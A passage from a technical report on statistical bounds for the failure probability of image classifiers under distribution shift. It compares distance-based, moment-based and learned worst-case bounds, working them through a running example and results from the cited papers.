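Applying a function to the perturbation cannot increase the distance between two distributions. The distance between two margin distributions is therefore at most the distance between the corresponding pixel distributions, and often much less. However, an assessor who uses the distance between margin distributions needs a separate radius for every network and image.

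Total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, is simpler. If it is at most $\eta$, the failure probability can rise by at most $\eta$. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, use the known relation

$$H^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \sqrt2\,H$$

to carry results from one distance to the other. The conversion costs a lot in both directions. A total variation of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.0114 directly, but 0.031 after conversion to a Hellinger radius of 0.1. A Hellinger radius of 0.1 gives 0.031 directly and 0.143 by way of total variation. An assessor should use whichever distance the evidence supports.

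That study certifies how fairly a model treats groups of people and finds tighter bounds when only the sizes of the groups can change. The same restriction also tightens the bound for perturbations. Suppose 90% of perturbations are of a type that gives the Gaussian margin and 10% are of a type that gives the Laplace margin. If the Hellinger distance between the old and new proportions is at most 0.1, the Laplace share can rise to 20%, and the failure probability is at most 0.0025. The general bound at the same radius is 0.034 because it also allows the noise within each type to change.

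### A cap on the density ratio

Instead of an overall distance, the assessor can limit how much more likely any perturbation becomes. If $q \le c\,q_0$ everywhere, then

$$p(\omega)=\int_{\text{failures}} q \;\le\; c\int_{\text{failures}} q_0 = c\,p_0.$$

This bound is again the exact worst case as long as $c\,p_0\le1$. With $c=5$, the running example gives 0.0068, or 0.015 using the sampled limit. Unlike the Hellinger bound, this one goes to zero as $p_0$ does, so it fully reflects improvements in the classifier.

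The assumption is strong because the ratio between two plausible densities can exceed any finite cap, as the ratio of the Laplace density to the Gaussian does in the tails. In high dimensions, the ratio can be very large even for two distributions within the same perturbation budget. A cap is easier to defend when only the frequencies of known conditions can change. If no condition becomes more than $c$ times as frequent as in the recording, and the noise within each condition stays the same, the density ratio is at most $c$.

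For graded losses, the worst case under a cap of $c$ is the average loss over the worst $1/c$ share of reference perturbations. Financial analysts call this average conditional value-at-risk. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon et al., 2022) uses it to train classifiers that should withstand all but a small share of perturbations. Setting $c=1$ gives the ordinary average loss, and as $c$ grows, the method approaches adversarial training.

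Applied to margins, conditional value-at-risk gives a lower bound on the average margin, which a failure count does not. In the running example with $c=10$, the lowest tenth of the reference margins averages 1.25, so no admissible distribution can have an average margin below 1.25, although the failure probability can rise to 0.0135.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, move between the same extremes in another way. They measure robustness by

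$$\|\ell\|_k=\big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega_0}[\ell^k]\big)^{1/k},$$

which is the average loss at $k=1$ and approaches the worst loss as $k$ grows. For a plain failure it equals $p_0^{1/k}$. In the running example this is 0.00135 at $k=1$, 0.037 at $k=2$ and 0.52 at $k=10$.

Bounding the failure probability for a stated set of distributions requires combining the norm with Hölder's inequality. If the corresponding norm of the density ratio, $\|q/q_0\|_{k'}$ with $1/k+1/k'=1$, is at most $R$, then $p(\omega)\le R\,p_0^{1/k}$. The case $k=1$ is the density cap, with $R=c$. At $k=2$ and $R=1.1$, the bound in the running example is 0.040. With a larger $k$, the assessor has to assume less about extreme density ratios, but the bound is weaker.

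### Wasserstein distance

A small brightness shift can produce a Hellinger distance near 1 because the Hellinger distance ignores how far apart perturbations are. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It treats a distribution as a pile of sand, and measures the least average distance that the grains must travel to turn one pile into another:

$$W(\omega,\omega_0) = \inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon'\|.$$

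Here $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing perturbations $\varepsilon'$ from $\omega_0$ with perturbations $\varepsilon$ from $\omega$.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, solve the worst case for this distance and many related ones. Let $c(\varepsilon')$ be the distance from a reference perturbation to the nearest failing one. For a radius $r$, the worst-case failure probability is

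$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{\omega_0}\big[\max(0,\,1-\lambda\,c(\varepsilon'))\big]\Big\}.$$

A search over all distributions thus reduces to a search over one number $\lambda$, with an average over the reference distribution alone.

The worst distribution moves the perturbations nearest to the decision boundary first, because they have to move the least to become failures, and continues until the average movement reaches $r$. The last perturbations moved are at distance $1/\lambda^*$ from a failure, where $\lambda^*$ is the best $\lambda$. If the reference distribution puts zero probability on exactly that distance, the worst-case failure probability is the reference probability of being within $1/\lambda^*$ of a failure.

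In the running example, with distance measured in units of the margin and a radius of 0.05, all margins between 0 and 1.37 drop to zero in the worst distribution. About 5% of perturbations move, by an average of nearly 1 each, and the failure probability becomes 0.052. A radius of 0.001 gives 0.0052, almost four times the original probability. The bound is large because the radius limits only the average distance moved, so a few perturbations can move a long way while the rest stay where they are.

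The bound can also account for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, since the quantity inside the average lies between 0 and 1 for any $\lambda$ chosen in advance. With 3,000 recorded margins and the best $\lambda$, the allowance for sampling error adds 0.022 at 95% confidence, bringing the bound to about 0.074. The assessor needs to record each margin, because a count of failures does not show how many other perturbations came close to causing a failure.

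The Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a small change, converts a distance in pixels into a distance in margins. Weber and colleagues note that finding this constant exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case, and that loose estimates soon give trivial bounds. They compared their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates, using small smooth networks on two Gaussian clusters in the plane. Both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. But each input had only two coordinates over which a shift's Hellinger distance could accumulate.

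In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) apply a random transformation to the input, such as a change of colour or brightness, before the model makes its prediction. They prove a lower limit on the model's accuracy for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. The guarantee applies to the randomised model, so an engineer has to deploy the model with the random transformation.

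### Small shifts for most perturbations, large ones for a few

An average limit is a poor description of a sensor that drifts slightly all the time and occasionally breaks down. A Lévy-Prokhorov set describes these two effects with separate numbers. All but a share $\eta$ of perturbations shift by at most $s$, and the remaining share can go anywhere. Measured in margins, the worst-case failure probability is

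$$\Pr_{\omega_0}[\,g\le s\,]+\eta.$$

In the running example, the bound on the failure rate is 0.0016 with $s=0.05$ and no breakdowns. It rises to 0.0116 if 1% of perturbations can shift by any amount. The Wasserstein bound at radius 0.05 is larger, at 0.052, because it limits only the average shift. To account for sampling error, the assessor counts the recordings with a margin of 0.05 or less. Five such recordings in 3,000 give a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.0035, and adding the 1% raises the bound to 0.0135.

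In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) prove this result for a general score. They apply it to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels large enough to contain the correct one with a stated probability. The method computes a score for each calibration example and uses a high quantile of those scores as the threshold for including a label. To allow for a shift, Aolaritei and colleagues raise the quantile level by $\eta$ and then add $s$ to the threshold. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same two adjustments to safe planning.

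Aolaritei and colleagues tested the adjusted method on MNIST and ImageNet by adding uniform noise to every pixel and replacing up to 5% of the test labels with neighbouring ones. The target was for the predicted label sets to contain the correct label for 90% of images. Over 30 random splits of the data, the adjusted method met this target, while ordinary conformal prediction fell further below it as the shift grew. The adjusted method's label sets were much smaller on MNIST than those of an earlier method based on chi-square divergence, and about the same size on ImageNet.

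Aolaritei and colleagues used a factor of 2 to convert pixel noise into scores in all these tests. A Lipschitz constant estimated from data gave a loose bound, so they chose a smaller factor that worked in practice. The measured coverage is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it for an arbitrary factor. Coverage could fall below 90% for a network that magnified some shift by more than a factor of 2.

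Aolaritei and colleagues also ran tests on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, using a range of values for $s$ and $\eta$ and images from camera positions that were not in the training data. Of the pairs of values that reached 90% coverage, those that gave the smallest sets produced about seven labels out of 182. But finding those pairs requires correct labels for images from the new cameras, and they leave automatic estimation of $s$ and $\eta$ to future work.

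### Where the radius comes from

All these bounds depend on a radius that the assessor must supply. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is still largely an open problem for realistic inputs. An assessor with enough samples from the new distribution to estimate the distance could usually run the classifier on them and count failures instead.

In the running example, the worst-case failure probability at a radius of 0.1 is 0.031. An assessor who draws just 94 perturbations from the new distribution and sees no failures obtains the same bound at 95% confidence, without assuming anything about distance. If the true failure probability is still 0.00135, the chance of seeing no failures is 88%. Even when two distributions at distance 0.1 are fully known, telling them apart with a 5% error rate in each direction takes at least 83 draws. Estimating the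 distance between unknown distributions of 3,072 colour values would take far more.

The objection is weaker when correct labels are expensive. Counting failures requires labels, but Weber and colleagues point out that unlabelled images could in principle be enough to estimate the distance if the images change but the rule for labelling them does not. The same estimate would then apply to every network. The advantage of not needing labels disappears when an assessor adds recorded noise to an image whose label is already known.

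Physical knowledge can also provide a radius without samples. Blanchet and Murthy note that any valid pairing of two distributions bounds the transport distance between them from above. Suppose a camera's specification guarantees that ageing shifts each colour value by at most half a step out of 255. If each perturbation of the new camera is paired with its aged version, no perturbation moves further than that. If such a shift changes the margin by at most 0.05, the failure probability in the running example is at most 0.0016. The Hellinger distance can't be used this way, because it can be close to 1 even for a shift this small.

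An assessor who has no evidence for a radius can reverse the calculation and report how large a shift the classifier tolerates. If the highest acceptable failure probability is 0.01, the tolerated Hellinger distance in the running example is 0.045 when $p_0$ is known and 0.032 when the assessor has only the sampled limit. An engineer can compare these figures with the distances that familiar changes produce. For instance, increasing the standard deviation of the margin by 10% produces a distance of 0.048, which exceeds both figures, although the failure probability after that change would be only 0.0032.

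## Bounds from a mean, a variance or a range

Sometimes the assessor has no reference distribution, only a few numbers, such as the mean and standard deviation of the noise from a sensor's data sheet. The admissible set then contains every distribution with those values. This set is easier to justify than one defined by a Hellinger radius, because engineers routinely measure means and variances. The bounds on the failure rate are often high, since very different distributions can share the same mean and variance.

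### Cantelli's inequality

Suppose the assessor knows only the mean $\mu > 0$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the margin. For any number $u \ge 0$, the parabola

$$\frac{(\mu - g + u)^2}{(\mu+u)^2}$$

is at least 1 for every failing margin ($g \le 0$) and never negative elsewhere. Its average is therefore at least the failure probability, and that average depends only on $\mu$ and $\sigma$:

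$$\Pr[g \le 0] \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(\mu+u)^2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $u = \sigma^2/\mu$, which gives Cantelli's inequality:

$$\Pr[g \le 0] \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\mu^2}.$$

In the running example, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the bound is 0.1, about 74 times the Gaussian value. No smaller bound is possible from the mean and standard deviation alone, because a margin that equals 0 with probability 0.1 and 10/3 with probability 0.9 has this mean and standard deviation and fails 10% of the time. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) also describes the inequality as sharp.

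The bound falls slowly as the classifier improves. It reaches 0.001 only when the mean margin is 31.6 standard deviations above zero, whereas if the margin were Gaussian, the failure probability would reach 0.001 at 3.1 standard deviations.

The mean alone gives no useful bound, because a few enormous margins could offset any number of failures. If the assessor also knows that the margin never exceeds 5, Markov's inequality applied to $5-g$ gives a bound of $2/5 = 0.4$. Once the standard deviation is known, the upper limit of 5 doesn't tighten the bound, because the only margins in the worst case are 0 and 10/3.

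### Adding facts about the shape

Many familiar distributions have a single peak, and Cantelli's worst case has two. For a single-peaked margin whose mean is at least $\sqrt{5/3}$ standard deviations above zero, the one-sided Vysochanskij-Petunin inequality multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9:

$$\Pr[g\le 0] \;\le\; \frac49\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\mu^2}.$$

This gives 0.044 in the running example. In the worst case, the margin is 10/3 with probability 13/15 and is otherwise uniformly distributed between −5/3 and 10/3. One third of that interval lies below zero, so the failure probability is 2/15 × 1/3 = 2/45, which equals the bound.

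The next table shows how much additional facts help in the running example. Each figure is the exact worst case given the facts in its row.

| Facts about the margin, besides a mean of 3 | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| Never above 5 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation 1, symmetric | 0.056 |
| Standard deviation 1, single peak | 0.044 |
| Standard deviation 1, single peak, symmetric | 0.025 |
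| Standard deviation 1, third and fourth moments of a Gaussian | 0.024 |
| Gaussian | 0.00135 |

Even when four moments match those of a Gaussian, the bound is 18 times the Gaussian failure probability. An assessor also needs a reason to believe that the margin's distribution has a single peak. Because the network is non-linear, the margin may have more than one peak even if the noise in every pixel has only one. A camera that records both clear and foggy scenes may well produce a margin with two peaks.

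### Conditional value-at-risk

All these bounds start from the mean and variance of the margin, but a data sheet describes the noise at the input, which passes through the whole network before it affects the margin. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) starts from the mean and covariance of the input. The covariance is a matrix that shows the variance of each input value and how each pair of values varies together.

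Kishida measures risk by conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the same average over the worst cases that arises under a cap on the density ratio. For a loss $L$ and a worst share $\tau$ of cases, the formal definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau[L] = \inf_{\beta}\Big\{\beta+\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\beta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\beta$ is the loss at which the worst share begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which losses in that share exceed $\beta$. The worst-case CVaR is the highest CVaR over all distributions with the given mean and covariance.

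If the worst-case CVaR of the loss $L=-g$ is negative, the failure probability is below $\tau$ for every admissible distribution. The loss is zero or more when the classifier fails, and CVaR is the average loss over the worst share $\tau$ of outcomes. If failures had probability $\tau$ or more, that share would consist entirely of failures, and its average loss could not be negative.

For a margin with known mean and standard deviation, the average of the lowest share $\tau$ is at least

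$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}},$$

and some distribution attains this value. In the running example it is 1 at $\tau=0.2$ and exactly 0 at $\tau = 0.1$, which is Cantelli's bound again.

### From the input's covariance to the network's output

Let $\xi$ be the random network input, with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and append a 1 to form $\bar\xi = (\xi, 1)$. The matrix

$$\Omega=\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma+mm^\top & m\\ m^\top & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

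contains the averages of all products of two entries of $\bar\xi$. Any quadratic function of the input has the form $\bar\xi^\top H\bar\xi$ for some symmetric matrix $H$. Its worst-case CVaR is

$$\inf_{\beta,\,N}\Big\{\beta+\frac1\tau\operatorname{Tr}(\Omega N)\;:\; N\succeq 0,\;\; N\succeq H-\beta J\Big\},$$

where $J$ has a 1 in its last corner and zeros elsewhere. The sign $\succeq$ means that the difference between the two sides, used as a quadratic function, is never negative. The two conditions place the function $\bar\xi^\top N\bar\xi$ above both 0 and $L-\beta$, just as the parabola in Cantelli's proof lies above the failure indicator. The trace $\operatorname{Tr}(\Omega N)$ is the average of this function, and it is the same for every admissible distribution. Problems of this kind, with a linear objective and matrix conditions, are called semidefinite programs, and standard software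 solves them when the matrices are not too large.

A network is not a quadratic function, so Kishida describes its units by quadratic constraints, following a framework by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas. A ReLU unit turns its input $z$ into $a=\max(0,z)$, which is equivalent to three conditions:

$$a\ge0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a(a-z)=0.$$

Let $v$ be the list of all input values and hidden-unit outputs, with a 1 at the end. Weighting the ReLU conditions and adding them up gives a quadratic function $v^\top M_{\text{mid}}\,v$ that is never negative for values the network can actually produce. A second matrix $M_{\text{in}}$ describes the inputs, and a third, $M_{\text{out}}$, describes the safety requirement, with $v^\top M_{\text{out}}\,v\le 0$ when the output is safe. The program looks for weights such that

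$$M_{\text{in}}+M_{\text{mid}}+M_{\text{out}}\preceq 0.$$

If it finds them, then $v^\top M_{\text{out}}\,v\le -v^\top M_{\text{in}}\,v$ for every input, because the middle term is nonnegative. CVaR never decreases when a loss increases, so the worst-case CVaR at the output is at most the worst-case CVaR at the input. The formula with $\Omega$ gives the input value. If that value is zero or less, the output meets the risk requirement for every distribution with that mean and covariance.

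The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a safe network may not satisfy it. It also scales poorly, because the matrices have one row for every input value and hidden unit, plus one. A network with 64 inputs and 32 hidden units needs 97 rows, while the input values of a CIFAR-10 image alone would need 3,072.

Kishida proves that for inputs with mean zero, in the special case of an ellipsoid shaped by the covariance, the method gives the same safe set as an earlier one based on Chebyshev's inequality. With $d$ inputs, both use

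$$\xi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\xi\le \frac{d}{\tau}.$$

For 64 inputs and $\tau=0.2$, the limit is 320. An ellipsoid that contains 80% of Gaussian inputs needs a limit of about 73, so the distribution-free ellipsoid is about twice as wide in every direction. The newer method also handles regions with flat sides, which classification requires.

### The digit experiment

Kishida tested classification on 1,797 handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels, with a risk level of $\tau=0.2$. The network had one hidden layer of 32 units and 98% test accuracy. The inputs came from six distributions designed to have the same mean and covariance as the images of the digit 6, so the randomness represents variation between images of a 6 rather than noise on one image.

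The table gives the margin of label 6 over the best other label. The last column is this report's own calculation, which applies Cantelli's inequality to the mean and standard deviation in the same row.

| Input distribution | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Average of lowest fifth | Failure rate | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.105 | 1.135 | 6.450 | 0% | 1.9% |
| Normal | 7.116 | 1.927 | 4.280 | 0% | 6.8% |
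| Weibull | 7.324 | 2.266 | 3.834 | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| Lognormal | 7.424 | 2.379 | 3.869 | 1.4% | 9.3% |
| Power law | 7.637 | 2.797 | 3.941 | 2.7% | 11.8% |
| Student's t | 5.841 | 4.344 | −0.092 | 5.7% | 35.6% |

Under the heavy-tailed t-distribution, the lowest fifth of margins averaged slightly below zero, although the network still classified 94.3% of inputs correctly. CVaR shows this weakness because it accounts for the size of the failures.

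The margin's standard deviation is nearly four times as large under the t-distribution as under uniform noise, even though the two input distributions were meant to have the same mean and variance. An assessor who measured the margin's mean and variance under uniform noise and applied Cantelli's inequality would get an upper bound of 1.9%, well below the 5.7% failure rate under the t-distribution. Bounding the failure rate from known input moments requires a method such as Kishida's, which covers every input distribution with those moments.

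The experiment gives only limited evidence about the certificate because Kishida reports the sampled margins but not whether the digit passed the matrix condition. The requirement also treats each wrong label separately, so at a level of 0.2, each of the nine wrong labels could outscore the correct one up to 20% of the time. These limits add up to 1.8, which gives no useful bound on the total failure probability. Bounding the total by 0.2 by adding the limits takes a level of about 0.022 per label. As printed, the requirement also subtracts the scores in the wrong order, so the correct label would have to score lower than the wrong ones.

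### Ranges of independent inputs

An assessor who knows that the input values vary independently can use their ranges instead of their variances. Let $D_i$ be the largest change in the margin that input value $i$ can cause on its own, whatever the other values are. McDiarmid's inequality then gives

$$\Pr[g\le 0]\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\mu^2}{\sum_i D_i^2}\right).$$

*Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities* (Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz, 2008) uses this bound to certify engineering systems. It defines the verification diameter as the square root of $\sum_i D_i^2$ and the confidence factor as the mean margin divided by that diameter. Bounding the failure probability by 0.001 requires a confidence factor of 1.86, and bounding it by one in a million requires only 2.63.

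If each of 3,072 colour values in the running example can change the margin by at most 0.04, the bound is 0.026. An adversary who controlled all the values might be able to lower the margin by as much as 123, but independent noise is very unlikely to push so many values in the harmful direction at once. The bound is sensitive to the ranges, rising to 0.096 with 0.05 per value and to 0.56 with 0.1. In this example it cannot be below 0.011, because the variance of the margin is at most a quarter of $\sum_i D_i^2$, so a standard deviation of 1 requires a sum of at least 4.

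Independence is plausible for electronic noise in separate pixels, but not for fog, blur or a change in brightness, which affect many pixels together. Finding the ranges $D_i$ is also hard for a neural network, because each one requires a search over all possible settings of the other inputs. An incomplete search can make $D_i$, and therefore the bound, too small.

The mean margin is usually unknown too. Lucas and colleagues estimate it from $n$ independent samples and subtract a safety allowance of

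$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i D_i^2}\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

With ranges of 0.04, an observed mean of 3 and 95% confidence, the bound rises from 0.026 to 0.062 with 100 samples, but only to 0.030 with 3,000.

Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, considered this approach for binary classifiers. They did not compute a McDiarmid bound, citing the finding of Lucas and colleagues that certifying a complete black box can take an infeasible number of tests. For a failure probability of 0.001, that number is 3.5 million under Hoeffding's inequality, but the exact rule for a sample without failures requires only 6,905 tests.

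Günther and Liggesmeyer instead assume that the score is normally distributed, estimate its mean and standard deviation, and allow for the error in both estimates. They tested this on breast cancer data with a linear classifier. For malignant samples, whose scores passed a normality test, the estimated failure probability was 1.6% without the allowance for error and 6.4% with it, and the classifier failed on 0.8% of test samples. For benign samples, whose scores failed the normality test, the estimate without the allowance was 3.0%, and the classifier failed on 4.5%. They conclude that the method does not work when the scores are not normally distributed. They also acknowledge that their upper bound is not mathematically guaranteed, because they replace an expected value in the formula with its observed value.

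The same estimated means and standard deviations give Cantelli bounds of about 18% for malignant samples and 22% for benign ones, before any allowance for estimation error. If the distribution of scores has a single peak, the bounds fall to about 8% and 10%. These are not far above the 6.4% and 7.5% that Günther and Liggesmeyer obtained with their allowance for estimation error, and they do not require the scores to be normally distributed.

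### The best bound for any set of facts

Cantelli's and McDiarmid's inequalities each require a particular set of facts, which rarely matches what an assessor knows. Optimal uncertainty quantification, the framework of Owhadi and colleagues, treats whatever facts the assessor knows as constraints and computes the highest failure probability consistent with all of them.

Owhadi and colleagues prove that the search over infinitely many distributions can often be restricted to mixtures of a few point masses. If the only constraint besides independence is on the mean, two points for each independent input are enough. They explain the simplest case with a seesaw that must stay balanced with as much weight as possible at or beyond a threshold. The solution is to put that weight exactly at the threshold and the rest as far away as possible on the other side. In the worst case for Cantelli's inequality,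 the failing margins are also exactly at the threshold of zero.

Their main example is a small steel ball fired at a steel plate, where failure means the ball does not pierce the plate. The engineer knows the ranges of the plate's thickness, the angle and the speed, and knows that the three are independent. The engineer also knows that the mean area of the hole is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm².

| What the engineer knows or uses | Upper bound on failure |
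|---|---|
| McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| Best bound from the same facts | 43.7% |
| Formula for the hole's area also known | 37.9% |
| Median speed also known | 30.0% |
| Exact uniform distribution of all three inputs | 3.8% |

A better calculation from the same information lowers the bound from 66.4% to 43.7%. The worst case behind the 37.9% bound fixes the speed and angle and splits the probability for thickness between the two ends of its range, so Owhadi and colleagues suggest reducing the uncertainty in thickness first.

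For a known classifier, the corresponding problem is to find a few perturbations and their probabilities. Each perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the network makes the problem non-convex. The 37.9% came from a genetic algorithm that evaluated the formula about 15,300 times, with no proof that it had found the maximum. A search that misses the maximum underestimates the worst case, so its result is not a conservative estimate.

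### Too loose for rare failures?

An engineer who needs a failure probability below 0.001 will find bounds such as 0.1 or 37.9% useless. Owhadi and colleagues attribute the gap between an optimal bound and the true value to missing information, not to a weak method. In their view, a bound is tight or loose only relative to the information used to derive it.

The reply is correct for Cantelli's inequality, because the network does fail 10% of the time under a distribution with exactly the stated mean and variance. It doesn't hold for McDiarmid's bound of 66.4%, which is looser than its assumptions require, or for Kishida's matrix condition, which can reject a network that is safe for all admissible distributions.

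The reply also leaves the engineer without a certificate. To get one, they need a fact that rules out the worst case. Such a fact is easy to get in the running example, where 29 independent recordings without a failure give the same bound of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

### When the moments are estimates

The mean and variance are rarely known exactly, and putting estimates of them into Cantelli's inequality is unsafe. In the running example, the network fails on 10% of perturbations under the worst-case distribution, so a sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing no failures. Every margin in such a sample is 10/3, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula gives a failure probability of zero.

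Without a limit on the range, no sample size removes this problem completely. A perturbation that occurs once in a million draws and has a margin of −10 million would lower the true mean by 10, and a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss it.

Saw, Yang and Mo found a way around the problem in 1984. They do not try to bound the true moments, but compare the next draw with the estimated ones. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, state the result as follows. Let $\hat\mu_n$ and $\hat\sigma_n$ be the mean and standard deviation of $n$ independent margins. For any $\lambda$ chosen in advance,

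$$\Pr\big[\,|g_{n+1}-\hat\mu_n|\ge\lambda\hat\sigma_n\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{n+1}\left\lfloor\frac{(n+1)(n^2-1+n\lambda^2)}{n^2\lambda^2}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets round down to a whole number. Before rounding, the right side is approximately $1/\lambda^2+1/n$. The first term is the ordinary two-sided Chebyshev bound, and the second is the cost of estimating the moments.

The probability in this inequality is taken over both the sample and the next draw. Suppose an assessor certifies the classifier whenever the estimated mean is at least three estimated standard deviations above zero. The inequality with $\lambda=3$ then bounds the chance that the classifier is certified and then fails on the next perturbation. It does not give a 95% confidence limit on the failure probability.

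Counting failures gives a similar guarantee. If the assessor certifies only after $n$ draws without a failure, the chance that the assessor certifies and the next draw fails is $p(1-p)^n$, which is largest at $p=1/(n+1)$. The table compares the two rules.

| Sample size | Estimated moments, $\lambda=3$ | No failures in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.143 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.119 | 0.0037 |
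| 1,000 | 0.112 | 0.0004 |

With ten samples, estimating the moments raises the bound from 0.111 to 0.182. With 100 samples, most of this increase disappears, but the bound from counting is already more than 30 times tighter. A larger $\lambda$ would not make the bound from estimated moments as tight, because it can never fall below $1/(n+1)$.

Stellato and colleagues extend the inequality to $d$ values at once, which multiplies the bound by about $d$. Estimating the moments from $n$ samples then adds $d/n$, and $n$ must exceed $d$ for the sample covariance to be invertible. Kishida's digit experiment had about 180 images of sixes with 64 pixels each. If the assessor used an ellipsoid of inputs, estimation would add about 0.36, which is more than the risk level of 0.2. Even if only 40 pixels varied, it would add 0.22. Kishida treats the moments as known, but advises choosing the risk level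 with the size of the dataset in mind and checking the result on separate data.

An assessor who can record perturbations should therefore count failures. Moments are more useful when they come from a specification that the manufacturer enforces. If the specification fixes the mean and covariance of the noise, a bound based on them stays valid when the shape of the noise changes as the sensor ages, but a failure count taken when the sensor was new does not.

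## Non-parametric probabilistic robustness: learning the most harmful distribution

Sometimes an assessor knows only the perturbation budget and has no moments, list of types or reference distribution. For this case, Wang and colleagues search for the distribution within the budget that harms the classifier most. Their program trains a random generator of perturbations to cause failures, then counts how often the classifier fails on the generator's fresh output. They call the measure non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR). The title of the version published at ICML 2026 describes it as a "conservative risk estimator".

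### The definition and its place between two older measures

Let $\mathcal A$ be a set of distributions that put all their probability inside the budget. The NPPR of an input $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x) = \inf_{\omega\in\mathcal A}\;\Pr_{\varepsilon\sim\omega}[\,h(x+\varepsilon)=y\,] \;=\; 1-\sup_{\omega\in\mathcal A}p(\omega),$$

which is one minus the worst-case failure probability. The score of a whole classifier is the average over inputs.

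This definition is non-parametric because it does not restrict the noise to a family such as the Gaussians. However, the program that computes the estimate searches only among Gaussian mixtures with a fixed number of components, so the search is parametric. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in an appendix.

Operations researchers work with the same kind of infimum. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) studies conditions that must hold with a given probability under every distribution in a family, and derives explicit formulas for families defined by means and covariances. Those conditions are linear in the random data, but a neural network is not linear in its input, so Wang and colleagues have to search numerically.

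For any distribution $\omega_0$ in the admissible set,

$$\mathrm{AR}(x)\;\le\;\mathrm{NPPR}(x)\;\le\;1-p(\omega_0).$$

The right-hand inequality holds because an infimum cannot exceed any member of the set. For the left-hand one, adversarial robustness is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, the inequality holds because a probability cannot be negative. If it is 1, no perturbation in the budget causes a failure, so the classification is correct under every admissible distribution and NPPR is also 1. Averaging over inputs preserves both inequalities. If the set includes point masses, NPPR equals adversarial robustness.

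### The generator

The generator draws from a Gaussian mixture with density

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

Each component $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$, a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, and the weights add up to 1. Wang and colleagues use 3, 7 or 12 components. When the noise may depend on the image, the program runs the clean image through a trained classifier and takes values from its intermediate layers. Small neural networks, called heads, convert these values into the weights, means and covariances. Training adjusts only the generator's parameters $\phi$, not the classifier under assessment.

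A covariance matrix for all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image has 9.4 million entries, and a head with 256 hidden units would need about 2.4 billion parameters to output it. The program therefore applies the mixture to a shorter list $z$ of 128 or 256 numbers. For 128 numbers, the covariance head needs about 4.2 million parameters, while the means need about 33,000 and the weights of three components need 768. Wang and colleagues found that this imbalance can let the largest group of parameters dominate training, so they smooth each group's output at first and reduce the smoothing during training.

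To draw from the mixture, the program picks a component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and sets

$$z=\mu_k+A_k\xi,\qquad A_kA_k^\top=\Sigma_k,$$

where $\xi$ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers.

### Making the choice of component differentiable

Training relies on gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. The list $z$ varies smoothly with $\mu_k$ and $A_k$, so their gradients are easy to compute. Gradients for the weights are harder, because a tiny change in the weights either leaves the choice of component unchanged or switches it abruptly.

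Gumbel-Softmax replaces the abrupt choice with a smooth one. For each component, the program draws a uniform number $u_k$ between 0 and 1 and computes $G_k=-\ln(-\ln u_k)$, which has a Gumbel distribution. The component with the largest value of $\ln\pi_k+G_k$ is then component $k$ with probability exactly $\pi_k$. During training, the program does not pick this winner but gives each component a share

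$$w_k=\frac{\exp\big((\ln\pi_k+G_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big((\ln\pi_j+G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

and blends the draws from all components in these proportions. The temperature $\tau$ controls how even the blend is.

If three components have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and their Gumbel numbers are 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, the first component has the largest share, 0.58 at $\tau=1$ and 0.99 at $\tau=0.1$. Wang and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.1 during training. The high temperature gives every component a useful gradient early on, and lowering it makes the blends resemble real draws from the mixture.

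### From a short list to an image

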